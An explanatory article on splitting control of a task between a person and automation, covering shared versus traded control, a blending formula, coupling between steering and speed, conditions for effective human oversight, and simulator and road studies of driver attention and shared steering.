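# Dividing control of one task between a person and an AI

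## What it means to split one task by channel

In a car with cruise control on, the driver steers and a machine holds the speed. They do one job at the same time, and each works a control that the other leaves alone. Pilots divide flying with an autopilot in a similar way, and some surgeons divide the movement of an instrument with a robot. People who use AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites) can likewise keep some decisions for themselves while the agent does the rest.

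Splitting a task by channel is an alternative to handing over the whole task and watching, or approving every step before the machine takes it. Watching is dull, and a person who faces hundreds of approvals may stop reading them. Keeping one part of the task gives the person something to do, which may keep them attentive and able to step in. But the control they keep may make no difference when something goes wrong. The outcome depends on which part the person keeps, what they can know about the rest, and how strongly the parts affect each other.

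### Sharing and trading control

A channel is one separately controllable part of a task, such as the steering of a car, the thrust of an aircraft, an agent's access to the network, or the approval of its plan. The usual terms for dividing channels come from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes their definitions, which depend on timing. A person and a computer share control if they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control if they work on it at different times. A driver who steers while cruise control sets the speed is sharing control. Trading, or handing off, means that the whole task passes from one to the other, as when a driver switches on a system that both steers and sets the speed.

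*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) divides sharing into three types. In extension, the computer adds to what the person can do, as power steering does. In relief, it lightens the person's load. Inagaki's example is a lane-keeping system that detects the white lines and applies torque to help the driver steer. In partitioning, the person and computer take complementary portions of the work, as when the driver steers while the computer controls the speed, also Inagaki's example. Partitioning is splitting by channel, with each channel controlled by either the person or the computer. The other main form of shared control is blending, in which both give commands on the same channel and the system combines them.

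Inagaki's types overlap. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, point out that a game which works some of the controls for a disabled player at once extends what the player can do, relieves the player of a burden and partitions the task. Researchers also disagree about how to classify cruise control. Inagaki counts it as sharing, while de Winter and colleagues count adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a safe distance from the car in front, as traded control of the speed. Both classifications are reasonable, because Inagaki considers driving as a whole, which the driver and the system do together, and de Winter and colleagues consider only speed, which passes back and forth between them.

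Abbink and others proposed a stricter definition in 2018. They reserve "shared control" for a person and a machine jointly performing a task that either could, under the right conditions, perform alone. By that definition, a driver who only steers and a cruise control that only sets the speed do not share control. The wider sense is more useful for comparing splits with blends because it covers both.

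### One formula for all of them

A little notation settles most of these questions of naming. Number the channels of a task. On channel i, let h_i be the person's input, m_i the machine's input, and a_i the machine's share of the authority, a number from 0 to 1. The command that reaches the car (or the aircraft, or the robot) is

u_i = (1 − a_i) h_i + a_i m_i

With a_i = 0 the person's input goes through unchanged, and with a_i = 1 the machine's does. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft*, Tabassum and Bai (2021) review earlier work that uses such a blending factor to represent the degree of authority. Designers fix it at 0 or 1 or let it vary with the situation. Giving each channel its own a_i is enough to describe all the arrangements so far.

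| Arrangement | Machine's share of steering | Machine's share of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0 | 0 |
| Splitting: cruise control | 0 | 1 |
| Splitting: machine steers, driver works the pedals | 1 | 0 |
| Handed off: machine drives | 1 | 1 |
| Blending on the steering, in equal parts | 0.5 | 0 |

Splitting a task by channel sets each share to 0 or 1, so either the person or the AI fully controls each channel. Handing off switches all the shares at once, and blending sets at least one share between 0 and 1. For example, one powered wheelchair in Cimolino and Graham's collection averages the user's command with a path planner's and sends the result to its motors, which gives each a share of one half. The average can be worse than either command when the two aim at opposite sides of an obstacle.

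The shares can change during a task. Inagaki describes a flight on which the pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at take-off. In the climb they may keep the lateral part and leave the vertical part to automation, in the cruise they often give up both, and for the descent they may take one back. In the notation, with the lateral share first, the allocations are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), and then (0, 1) or (1, 0), so a single flight contains both splitting and handing off. Two functions allow only four fixed allocations between pilots and automation, and Inagaki regards none of them as practical for a whole flight, so designers have to decide both who performs each function and when that changes.

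A person or a machine also has to set each side's share of control. A driver who touches the brake switches cruise control off and takes back control of the speed. Automatic emergency braking can activate itself and override the driver. Tabassum and Bai gave the decision to a separate program, which calculates how long a drone on a possible collision course can wait for its remote pilot's delayed commands before the onboard system takes over. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the program raised the use of the pilot's commands by about 16 percent over the onboard system alone, with no near mid-air collisions. A mode is a state of the machine that fixes which channels it controls and by what rule. A person who is mistaken about which mode the machine is in (mode confusion) is therefore wrong about the shares.

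The formula does not fit every system. Power steering multiplies the driver's input and has no command of its own to mix in. When a lane-keeping motor and a driver both pull on one steering wheel, their forces add and the driver can overpower the motor by pulling harder, so the designer no longer fixes a_i beforehand. Some channels have no middle values, as when a person can only approve or refuse an agent's plan. That example also divides the task by stage, since the person settles the plan before the agent carries it out.

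### Coupling

The formula treats each channel separately, but in a moving car the channels affect one another. Coupling is the degree to which action on one channel changes what action on another can achieve. A simple calculation shows roughly how strong it can be.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when an obstacle appears 60 m ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 m to stop, so it stops just short of the obstacle. If the driver steers around the obstacle instead, accelerating sideways at 4 m/s², the car moves 2 m to the side in √(2 × 2 / 4) = 1 s and covers 30 m of road. It is still drifting sideways at that point. To finish the 2 m pointing straight ahead, the driver has to countersteer halfway, and the whole manoeuvre takes about 1.4 s and 42 m. Steering therefore takes less road than braking,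 but it is only possible if there is a free lane to steer into.

Reaction time widens the gap between braking and steering. Braking leaves less than 4 m to spare, which the car covers in an eighth of a second, faster than any driver can react. The simple sidestep leaves 30 m, or one full second. A driver who controls only the brake therefore can't avoid the collision, but one who controls the steering may still be able to. At town speeds, braking is the better option. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the length of the sidestep grows only in proportion to it. On these figures the two are equal at 16 m/s (58 km/h), and below that speed braking takes less road.

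*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) describes a similar simulation, in which an automated car at 25 m/s follows another at 16.7 m/s that suddenly brakes. The 26 m gap is shorter than the minimum safe braking distance of 42.3 m, so the system steers around the other car. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) summarises a 1994 survey of field tests, simulator experiments and accident data on human drivers. The survey found that drivers were more likely to brake than to steer, although steering, alone or with braking, was the better way to avoid the obstacle. Those studies are over thirty years old and predate electronic stability control, so the advantage of steering may be different in a modern car. They suggest that people who control both channels do not always use the one that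 would help.

Speed also affects steering directly. A car following a curve has a sideways acceleration of v²κ, where v is its speed and κ is the curvature of its path (one divided by the radius). At 30 m/s, a car on a curve with a radius of 225 m has a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If the machine raises the speed by a fifth, to 36 m/s, and the driver stays on the same curve, the sideways acceleration rises by 44 percent, to almost 5.8 m/s². Braking and turning also draw on the same tyre grip. Tyres that can supply 9 m/s² in total have only about 4 left for turning while the car brakes at 8, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. So the driver who has the wheel never fully controls where the car goes, since whoever sets the speed also changes what the steering can do.

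Software channels can also be coupled. An agent that can read a company's private files poses a modest risk of leaking them while it has no network access. Giving it network access makes the risk much larger, even if its file permissions stay the same. A person who controls one permission needs to know the state of the other.

### How often the machine gets a channel of its own

Cimolino and Graham's survey gives some idea of how designers divide tasks in practice. They collected 55 shared-control systems from six fields (video games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids, remote robots and surgery) and sorted them along four dimensions:

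- *AI role* is about who does which tasks, and when.
- *Supervision* is about whether either party steps in to correct the other's mistakes.
- *Influence* is about whether either party's commands depend on the other's.
- *Mediation* is about whether the system combines the two sets of commands or selects one.

The role called complementary comes closest to a pure split, because the AI has tasks of its own that the person never performs. One example is Origin, a woodworking router made by Shaper. The person moves the tool's frame across the wood, and the machine moves the cutter within the frame so that it follows the intended line.

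In Cimolino and Graham's table, 10 of the 55 systems are complementary, and none of the ten is a driving system. In 34 the AI is supportive, meaning it helps with tasks the person is also performing. In six the person can delegate tasks to the AI, in four the person can take over the AI's tasks, and one system allows both. The count of ten leaves out some splits, such as cruise control, which would count as delegation because the driver could hold the speed but chooses not to. They also looked for systems that were novel in some way, so their proportions reflect research designs more than what people use every day.

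According to the supervision column, neither party corrects the other in eight of the ten complementary systems, and the AI corrects the person in the other two. The person supervises the AI in none of the ten, but does so in 15 of the 55 systems overall, counting those where supervision is mutual. This makes sense because designers choose the complementary role when the person cannot do that part of the task or the machine does it better. Splitting a task does not automatically create oversight, so designers have to build it in.

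### When oversight is effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a test that works for any division of a task. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and argue that a person can serve that purpose only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides this. A broken one is what they call a pseudo-option.
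- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what state it is in, what the risks are, and what each possible intervention would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can boredom. Their example is a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to oversee that a normal person's mind wanders.
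- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter whose job is to hire the strongest candidates, and who must also check the hiring software for unfairness, may be torn between the two.

Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

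The driver with cruise control does fairly well. The wheel gives the driver causal power over direction at every moment, and the brake pedal gives causal power over speed. If a designer removed the driver's brake, the outcome of the 60 m emergency would depend on whether the next lane was free. The driver has good epistemic access to the road, which they have to watch in order to steer, but their access to the machine is less certain, since drivers can lose track of whether a system is on. Steering should help with self-control because it demands continuous attention, although only experiments can show how much. Fitting intentions take almost no effort to secure, because the driver is sitting in the car.

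Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that an interdisciplinary seminar adopted the four conditions in mid-2025, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates them to the design of oversight work. There is less direct evidence for the conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This fits the idea that causal power, knowledge and responsibility go together, but it concerns how people felt and does not establish that people with more of a choice prevent more crashes.

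Under the definitions in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), the driver's steering would count as control, not oversight. The paper uses "control" for operational measures, before or during use, that prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance and for finding and repairing failures afterwards. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision may add only a veneer of human oversight to an automated process. Langer and colleagues define oversight more widely, as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk, typically while the system runs. This definition covers both the driver and the person who clicks "approve", and the four conditions can then distinguish between them.

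A related demand concerns who takes the blame. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and others:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person's authority is what they have the right and the means to control, while their ability is what they can in fact control, given their skill, information, tools and time. A driver may have final authority over a fully autonomous car but be unable to exercise it because they have lost track of the road or are out of practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues see the same problem in a manager who signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without examining the candidates. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

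Coupling makes this rule harder to satisfy when people and machines split a task. If a driver only steers and the machine sets the speed, the driver's ability to control where the car goes shrinks as the speed rises. When the machine enters a bend too fast for the tyres to grip, no steering can keep the car on the road. Yet it is natural to hold the driver responsible, because the person steering seems to have authority over where the car goes. Ordinary cruise control avoids the problem because the driver chooses the speed and can cancel it by braking. When the person can't take back the other channel in this way, fairness requires either narrowing their responsibility or limiting the machine's channel so that their own stays effective.

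## Driving: automating the steering compared with automating the speed

Cruise control automates the speed while the driver steers, but a car could instead automate the steering while the driver controls the speed. The usual scales of automation put the two designs at the same level. Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, tested whether drivers respond to them in the same way, and concluded that drivers pay more attention to the road when they do the steering. This is plausible, and later work partly supports it, but the study's own evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion.

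### The Leeds experiment

The experiment used a simulator at the University of Leeds, with a real car cab inside a moving dome. Forty-nine experienced drivers drove the same 55 miles of three-lane motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes each time. Roughly 65 percent of the road was gentle curves. Everyone drove manually first. On the second drive, 25 of them (the wheel group) steered while adaptive cruise control held the car at 70 mph. The other 24 (the pedal group) controlled the speed while an automated system steered. On the third drive, the car controlled both steering and speed for everyone.

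The researchers told the drivers that the systems were 100 percent reliable, but also asked them to be as careful as they would be on a real road. Drivers could bring snacks, magazines, puzzles or a DVD and use them whenever they felt comfortable. Other traffic never interfered with them. The experiment therefore measured how much people choose to disengage from driving when they trust the system and have something more entertaining to do.

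| | Manual | One channel automated | Both automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD running, wheel group (share of drive) | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| DVD running, pedal group | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |
| Instances of eating, wheel group | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Instances of eating, pedal group | 3 | 22 | 33 |
| Heart rate, wheel group (beats per minute) | 83.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Heart rate, pedal group | 81.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 |

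On the second drive the DVD ran for about eight minutes on average in the pedal group and under two minutes in the wheel group. The effect sizes for the three drives were 0.15, 0.48 and 0.51. An effect size here is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. On the third drive the car did the same work for both groups, yet the pedal group still had the DVD on for almost twice as long. Carsten and colleagues take this as a sign that people carry habits over from one kind of automation to the next.

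Both groups also looked at the road ahead less with each drive, but the wheel group looked at it more than the pedal group throughout (effect sizes of 0.23, 0.52 and 0.45). Heart rate, which Carsten and colleagues used as a rough measure of effort, fell further in the pedal group when the first channel was automated.

The groups did not differ significantly in DVD use, glances at the road or heart rate at the 5 percent level. DVD use came closest, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.08 on the second and third drives. Carsten and colleagues give no test for eating. DVD use rose significantly from the first drive to the second in the pedal group but not in the wheel group, but they report no test of whether the two groups changed by different amounts. With only about 25 people in each group, a true effect of 0.5 would reach significance only about four times in ten, so these results are compatible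 with either a moderate real difference or none.

The glance data are also weak because much of the difference between the groups may have existed before automation. Among the 24 drivers who never turned the DVD on, the gap was already 0.63 on the first, manual drive and rose to 0.87 on the second, so most of it may reflect who happened to be in each group. Keeping the wheel also didn't stop attention from slipping. Relative to each group's own spread, gaze at the road fell by 0.65 in the wheel group and 0.50 in the pedal group between the first and second drives. The DVD figures are better evidence, because the pedal group started out watching the DVD slightly less than the wheel group and ended up watching it much more.

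Both groups did the drives in the same fixed order, so the order matters less for comparing them, but it makes the overall decline in attention hard to interpret. By the third drive, people had already spent an hour and a half on the same road and might have turned to the DVD out of boredom alone. Carsten and colleagues measured eyelid closure and found no steady build-up of fatigue, but drivers who weren't sleepy could still have been bored.

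### Why steering needs more looking

Carsten and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of control each task needs. On an open motorway, holding a speed is mostly feedback: the driver notices that the car has drifted from 70 mph and corrects it. Steering also has a large feed-forward part, in which the driver reads the road ahead and turns the wheel before the car goes off course. Someone who steers has to keep looking at the road, while someone who only works the pedals can check that no slower vehicle is close ahead and then look away for a while.

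A speed error usually takes much longer to matter than a steering error. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s) with 0.9 m of lane to spare on each side. If it points one degree off course, it drifts sideways at about 0.55 m/s and reaches the line in a little over 1.6 s. If it carries straight on where the road starts to bend with a radius of 1,000 m, as some of the Leeds curves did, it leaves the lane after √(2 × 1,000 × 0.9) ≈ 42 m, or 1.4 s. But a driver going 1 m/s faster than a car 50 m ahead has 50 s before reaching it.

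*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) builds a similar idea into a computer model. Its simulated driver divides its gaze between the road and a search task on an in-car screen. The longer it looks at the screen, the less certain it is of the car's position, until looking back at the road is worth more than continuing the search. When a lane-centring system is on, the simulated driver has learned to tolerate more uncertainty, so its glances at the screen get longer. Its glances get shorter on curves. The model's predictions agreed with data from human drivers in a laboratory and on real roads. This supports the account of steering, although the study did not compare lane centring with cruise control.

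On this account, how well a person keeps watching depends on how soon the part of the driving they control, steering or speed, would go wrong if they left it alone. How soon that happens depends on the road and the traffic as well as on which part they control. The Leeds pedal group had an unusually easy job, because there was no car in front of them unless they broke the speed limit. In stop-and-go traffic on a straight road, the pedals might need closer watching than the wheel.

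### Workload in the Southampton simulator

Mark Young and Neville Stanton had already varied the same two channels at the University of Southampton, measuring mental workload instead of attention to the road. For *Automotive automation* (1997), they had 30 people follow a car at 70 mph on a road with oncoming traffic. Each person drove for ten minutes under each of four arrangements, in random order to avoid the problem of a fixed sequence. Whenever they had attention to spare, they judged whether pairs of rotated stick figures matched. More correct answers meant that driving took up less of their mental capacity. After each drive, they also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

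| | Correct answers on the spare-time task | Rated workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 106 | 63.3 |
| Speed automated | 114 | 61.4 |
| Steering automated | 179 | 35.4 |
| Both automated | 215 | 19.6 |

Every difference was significant except the one between manual driving and automated speed. Automating the steering freed a lot of the driver's capacity and automating the speed freed hardly any, which is a much clearer result than the one from Leeds. One possible reason is that steering and speed are coupled, so automating the speed made steering harder. Drivers told the researchers that with the speed automated they felt forced along and couldn't slow down for corners as they normally would.

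Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. They report that eye movements in another simulator experiment fitted the theory. If they are right, a driver with very little to do may not have spare attention to watch for trouble, and has less attention available in an emergency than a busier driver.

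The 1997 experiment may have exaggerated the difference between automating steering and automating speed. Carsten and colleagues point out that it used a static simulator with the road shown on a monitor, and that drivers have to work harder at steering when they can't feel the car move. Oncoming traffic also made drifting out of the lane more dangerous than on a motorway, and cruise control had little to do because the speed was constant. Young and Stanton themselves later advised researchers, in *Taking the load off* (2004), to use tasks in which the speed varies.

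Their 2004 figures were much closer together. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, give the overall workload from those simulator studies as 57 percent for manual driving, 44 percent with speed automated, 41 percent with steering automated and 12 percent with both. On these numbers, workload depends little on whether the driver keeps the steering or the speed, but it falls sharply when the driver keeps neither.

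### Later studies of attention

Few later studies have compared automating only the steering with automating only the speed. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, compared manual driving, automated driving and the transitions between them. Drivers checked the speedometer and the central mirror less when the car drove itself, and shifted their gaze most during the transitions. No condition had the driver control only the steering or only the speed, so the results apply to handing over the whole driving task rather than dividing it.

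Studies on real roads mostly compare automating the speed alone with automating both speed and steering. The largest, *Multitasking while Driving* (Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang, 2023), analysed 31,378 sequences of touchscreen use from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. Compared with manual driving, the average glance at the screen was 12 percent longer with the speed automated and 36 percent longer with both automated. The odds of a glance lasting more than two seconds were 1.6 times as high with the speed automated and 3.6 times as high with both. Earlier research cited in the paper found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds doubles the risk of a crash.

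A month-long study of 20 volunteers in Massachusetts, run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points the same way. Ten of them had a car with adaptive cruise control, and the other ten had one that also kept itself in the lane. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers used their phones and took both hands off the wheel more often as they came to trust the systems. The loss of focus was greater among those with both systems, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

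These results fit the Leeds account, but drivers may look away more because the car is controlling both speed and steering, not because of the steering in particular. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a group whose cars automate only the steering, and neither road study had one. The drivers in the Mercedes cars also chose when to turn the systems on, and may have done so when the road was easy. Ebel and colleagues adjusted for speed and road curvature, but probably not for everything that makes a road feel safe.

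The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) comes closer to the full comparison. Forty-eight people drove a simulated highway four times over about two weeks, in four groups: no assistance, lane-keeping, automated speed, or both. After the first session, the drivers with automated speed looked out of the windscreen more than those with no assistance, apparently because they no longer needed to check the speedometer. So automating the speed can increase attention to the road, at least when drivers have no DVD to watch. However, the lane-keeping system is a poor match for the one in Leeds, because the driver was still steering. The system vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and nudged the car back if it crossed the line.

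Automating the steering does not always draw drivers' eyes away from the road either. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, found very similar gaze patterns overall whether people drove or the car did, even when the car replayed the driver's own steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* summarises an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues, in which drivers looked further ahead when the steering was automatic than when they steered themselves. Automatic steering frees drivers to look elsewhere, and where they look then depends on what else there is to look at, such as the DVD that the Leeds drivers had.

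### Watching the road and catching a failure

Nothing failed in the Leeds experiment, so it could not show whether the wheel group would have been better at stepping in. The drivers also knew exactly which channels the car controlled, whereas on real roads people sometimes get this wrong.

De Winter and colleagues did include failures in the second of their two experiments, in which 27 drivers followed another car through a simulated town under the same four arrangements. The drivers knew that the automation might switch off and leave them to respond. Once in each drive, it switched off just as the car in front braked hard from 50 km/h. Five drivers hit that car, all when the speed had been automated and they had been steering. On the Leeds account, these drivers should have been watching the road closely.

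| | Average gap when the car in front braked | Average time to brake | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 m | 1.53 s | 0 |
| Speed automated | 23 m | 1.29 s | 5 |
| Steering automated | 41 m | 1.79 s | 0 |
| Both automated | 21 m | 1.01 s | 0 |

The gap between the cars explains much of this. If both cars start at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 13.9 m for every second the driver behind delays. A gap of 41 m allows a delay of about 3 s, and one of 23 m allows only 1.7 s. The drivers who kept the pedals were slower to brake, but they had chosen to stay further back. For the drivers who kept the wheel, the machine set the gap, which determined how much time they had to correct its failure.

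The gap can't fully explain the collisions, because the car followed even more closely when both channels were automated, and nobody crashed. Those drivers braked sooner, perhaps because they only had to watch the car in front, while the drivers who were steering also had to follow a lane. This is weak evidence, since there were only five collisions and each drive lasted about six minutes. The Federal Highway Administration also cites an experiment by Strand and colleagues with the opposite result. After a failure, drivers in that experiment were more likely to hit a braking car if both channels had been automated than if only the speed had been.

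Drivers who are steering can still miss a fault in the speed control. In an earlier Southampton experiment, which Young and Stanton describe in their 1997 paper, adaptive cruise control failed to detect that the car in front was braking, and a third of the drivers hit that car.

Attention does matter when automation fails. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes an experiment in which the automation switched off without warning. Drivers took longer to take over, and left their lane more often, when they had been doing a visual task on a screen near the gear lever than when they had only been watching the road. Watching a DVD would probably do similar harm. But looking at the road is not enough. The drivers in Navarro's experiment who looked further ahead under automatic steering drove less stably once they took the wheel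 back.

People also tend to watch what their own part of the task requires. A driver who steers has good reason to watch the lane, but less reason to judge the distance to the car in front if a machine normally does that. Yet misjudging the distance may be more dangerous. Carsten and colleagues cite a 1970 analysis of driving in which experts rated how critical each part of the task was, on a scale from −20 to +20. Keeping position in the lane scored +5, or +11 with oncoming traffic, while keeping an adequate distance from the vehicle ahead scored up to +16. If a designer leaves the steering to the driver to keep them attentive, the machine handles the part of the task that those experts considered more critical.

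## Cars in which the driver and the lane-keeping system both steer

Many cars have a motor that turns the steering wheel to keep the car in its lane while the driver is also holding the wheel. This is blending, and unlike a clean split, it lets the driver feel what the motor is doing and correct it immediately. But if the motor can keep the car in its lane without help, the driver can stop steering and the car will carry on as before.

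### How the driver and the motor share a wheel

Engineers call this arrangement haptic shared control ("haptic" means working through touch). Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, define it as a method in which the person and the automation both apply forces to one control, whose position directly steers the vehicle. On a steering wheel it has four steps, which repeat many times a second:

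1. A camera finds the lane markings, and a computer works out the wheel angle that would keep the car near the centre of the lane.
2. The computer compares this target with the wheel's actual angle, and a motor applies a torque (a turning force) proportional to the difference.
3. The driver feels the torque through the rim.
4. The driver gives way to it, stays relaxed or resists, and the resulting angle of the wheel steers the car.

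The motor acts like a spring that ties the wheel to the target angle. If θ is the wheel's angle, θ* is the target and K is the stiffness of the spring, the motor's torque is

T_m = K(θ* − θ)

The tyres push the wheel back towards straight ahead with a torque of roughly −Cθ, and the driver adds a torque T_h. The wheel settles where the three cancel out:

θ = (T_h + Kθ*) / (C + K)

With the motor off, the driver's torque would hold the wheel at an angle h = T_h / C. Substituting this gives

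θ = (1 − a)h + aθ*, where a = K / (C + K)

The blending formula applies here too. The stiffness of the spring sets the machine's share of the steering, as long as the driver pushes no harder than usual.

Suppose debris lies on the right of the lane. The driver wants to hold the wheel 10° to the left, while the system's target is straight ahead. If C is 0.2 newton-metres (N·m) per degree, the driver is used to applying 2 N·m for that angle. The table compares a weak spring with a stiff one, using round numbers.

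| | Weak spring (K = 0.2) | Stiff spring (K = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's share | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Angle if the driver pushes with the usual 2 N·m | 5° | 1° |
| Torque the driver needs to reach 10° | 4 N·m | 20 N·m |
| The same as a force on the rim of a 38 cm wheel | 21 N | 105 N |
| Angle with no hands on the wheel when the target is 10° | 5° | 9° |

Overriding the weak spring takes a force equal to the weight of about 2 kg, and overriding the stiff one takes almost 11 kg. Most adults can manage the larger force, though probably not quickly or precisely. Abbink and colleagues point out that the driver can always override the system if designers hold the motor's torque below what people can produce. The weak spring turns the wheel only half as far as a bend requires (last row of the table), so the driver has to keep steering. That may be an advantage if the aim is to keep the driver involved.

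*Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes direct sharing, in which the driver and the machine work the same physical control, from indirect sharing, in which a computer mixes the machine's command with the driver's after the driver has turned the wheel. Indirect sharing is possible in cars that steer by wire, with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. With direct sharing, drivers can feel the machine's contribution through the wheel as they steer. Indirect sharing still leaves them some control, but Abbink and colleagues expect it to be harder to oversee, because drivers can't tell from the wheel what the machine is contributing and so don't know when to disagree.

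### Lane keeping, effort and conflict

Drivers stay in their lane better when the system steers with them. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which a motorised steering wheel improved lane following by at least 30 percent and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29 percent. Abbink and colleagues found ample evidence of short-term benefits, including lower effort, but little evidence about the effects over months of use. They also found that none of the user studies with a fixed level of support explained how the designers chose the forces, though most designers seem to have used trial and error.

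The reduced need to look may also be a drawback. The Leeds researchers thought that having to steer keeps drivers' eyes on the road. If they were right, a motor that lets drivers steer with fewer glances may weaken that effect.

The forces can also work against the driver. People often apply more torque with guidance than without it, because their intended path differs from the computer's and they have to push against the system to follow it. Griffiths and Gillespie describe a trade-off for designers, in which a stiff spring is hard to overpower but a weak one lets errors grow. Some production systems push back so hard that drivers complain of fighting them. Some carmakers have responded with a motor that resists firmly when the driver first turns the wheel and then quickly gives way.

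### When the support is withdrawn

A driver who has got used to a steady push on the wheel from the lane-keeping system steers less accurately for a short time after the push stops, because they still compensate for it. Guidance that acts only near the edge of the lane tends not to have this effect, since the driver does most of the steering without it.

Shared steering may also affect drivers' skill over time. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a shared wheel can teach people to drive a simulated race car. The machine controlled the speed throughout, so the driver and the machine shared only the steering. Forty-eight people drove eight laps without steering help, then 25 training laps, and after a ten-minute break another eight laps without steering help. During training, one group had no steering help, another had full help on every lap, and a third had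 help that started at full strength and faded to nothing as the driver improved.

| | Score before training (0–100) | Score after | Average lap time after | Area driven outside the track after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43 | 68 | 112.2 s | 64 m² |
| Full help | 39 | 63 | 111.9 s | 111 m² |
| Fading help | 50 | 87 | 108.8 s | 19 m² |

The fading group scored significantly higher than both other groups and finished every lap of the final test. The full-help group did no better than people who had practised alone. Its average score was about 95 with help at the end of training, but fell to 63 without it. How well a driver and machine perform together can therefore be a poor guide to how well the driver would perform if the machine stopped.

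However, the driver and the system hardly shared control in the full-help condition. The motor produced one torque towards its target and a second meant to cancel the driver's own, so the driver could barely influence the wheel. This cancelling torque faded out at lower levels of help. The study is therefore better evidence about people who rest their hands on a self-steering wheel than about drivers who can override a system that steers gently. The fading group also received advice on how to behave at each stage, which may account for some of its lead. The ten-minute break was too short to test how long a skill lasts.

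### Cars that accept the driver's steering and cars that don't

Shen and colleagues told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel during training. In the month-long Massachusetts study of ordinary cars, however, drivers who had got used to lane centring were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving manually, IIHS reports.

Carmakers differ in how their lane centring responds when the driver steers. If the driver moves over within the lane to give a lorry more room, some cars keep the lane centring on, which the industry calls cooperative steering, while others switch it off. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, compared the two designs for IIHS in an online survey of 1,260 owners. The owners watched videos filmed from a car like their own with its automation on. In the most hazardous video,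 a pickup truck with a trailer swerved in and out of the next lane before the car passed it.

| System | Owners | Lane centring when the driver steers within the lane | Allows hands-free driving | Would have no hands on the wheel (hazardous video) | Would steer to one side (hazardous video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | 316 | Switches off | No | 9% | 33% |
| GM Super Cruise | 316 | Switches off, can return once the car is centred | Yes | 11% | 33% |
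| Ford BlueCruise | 314 | Stays on | Yes | 7% | 44% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 314 | Stays on | No | 3% | 41% |

The systems had these designs when the survey was done, between August 2023 and March 2024. After adjusting for how often people usually drove hands-free, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of the cooperative systems were 48 percent less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel in the hazardous video. They were 40 percent less likely to say so for a milder video in which the truck only drove close to the line, and there was no real difference on an empty road. They were also 26 to 36 percent more likely to say they would steer to one side, depending on the video.

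In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Mueller calls the gaps in hands-off driving "sizable differences". The gaps are sizable in relative terms, but in absolute terms they are about 5 percent of owners compared with 10 percent. Most people in every group said they would hold the wheel.

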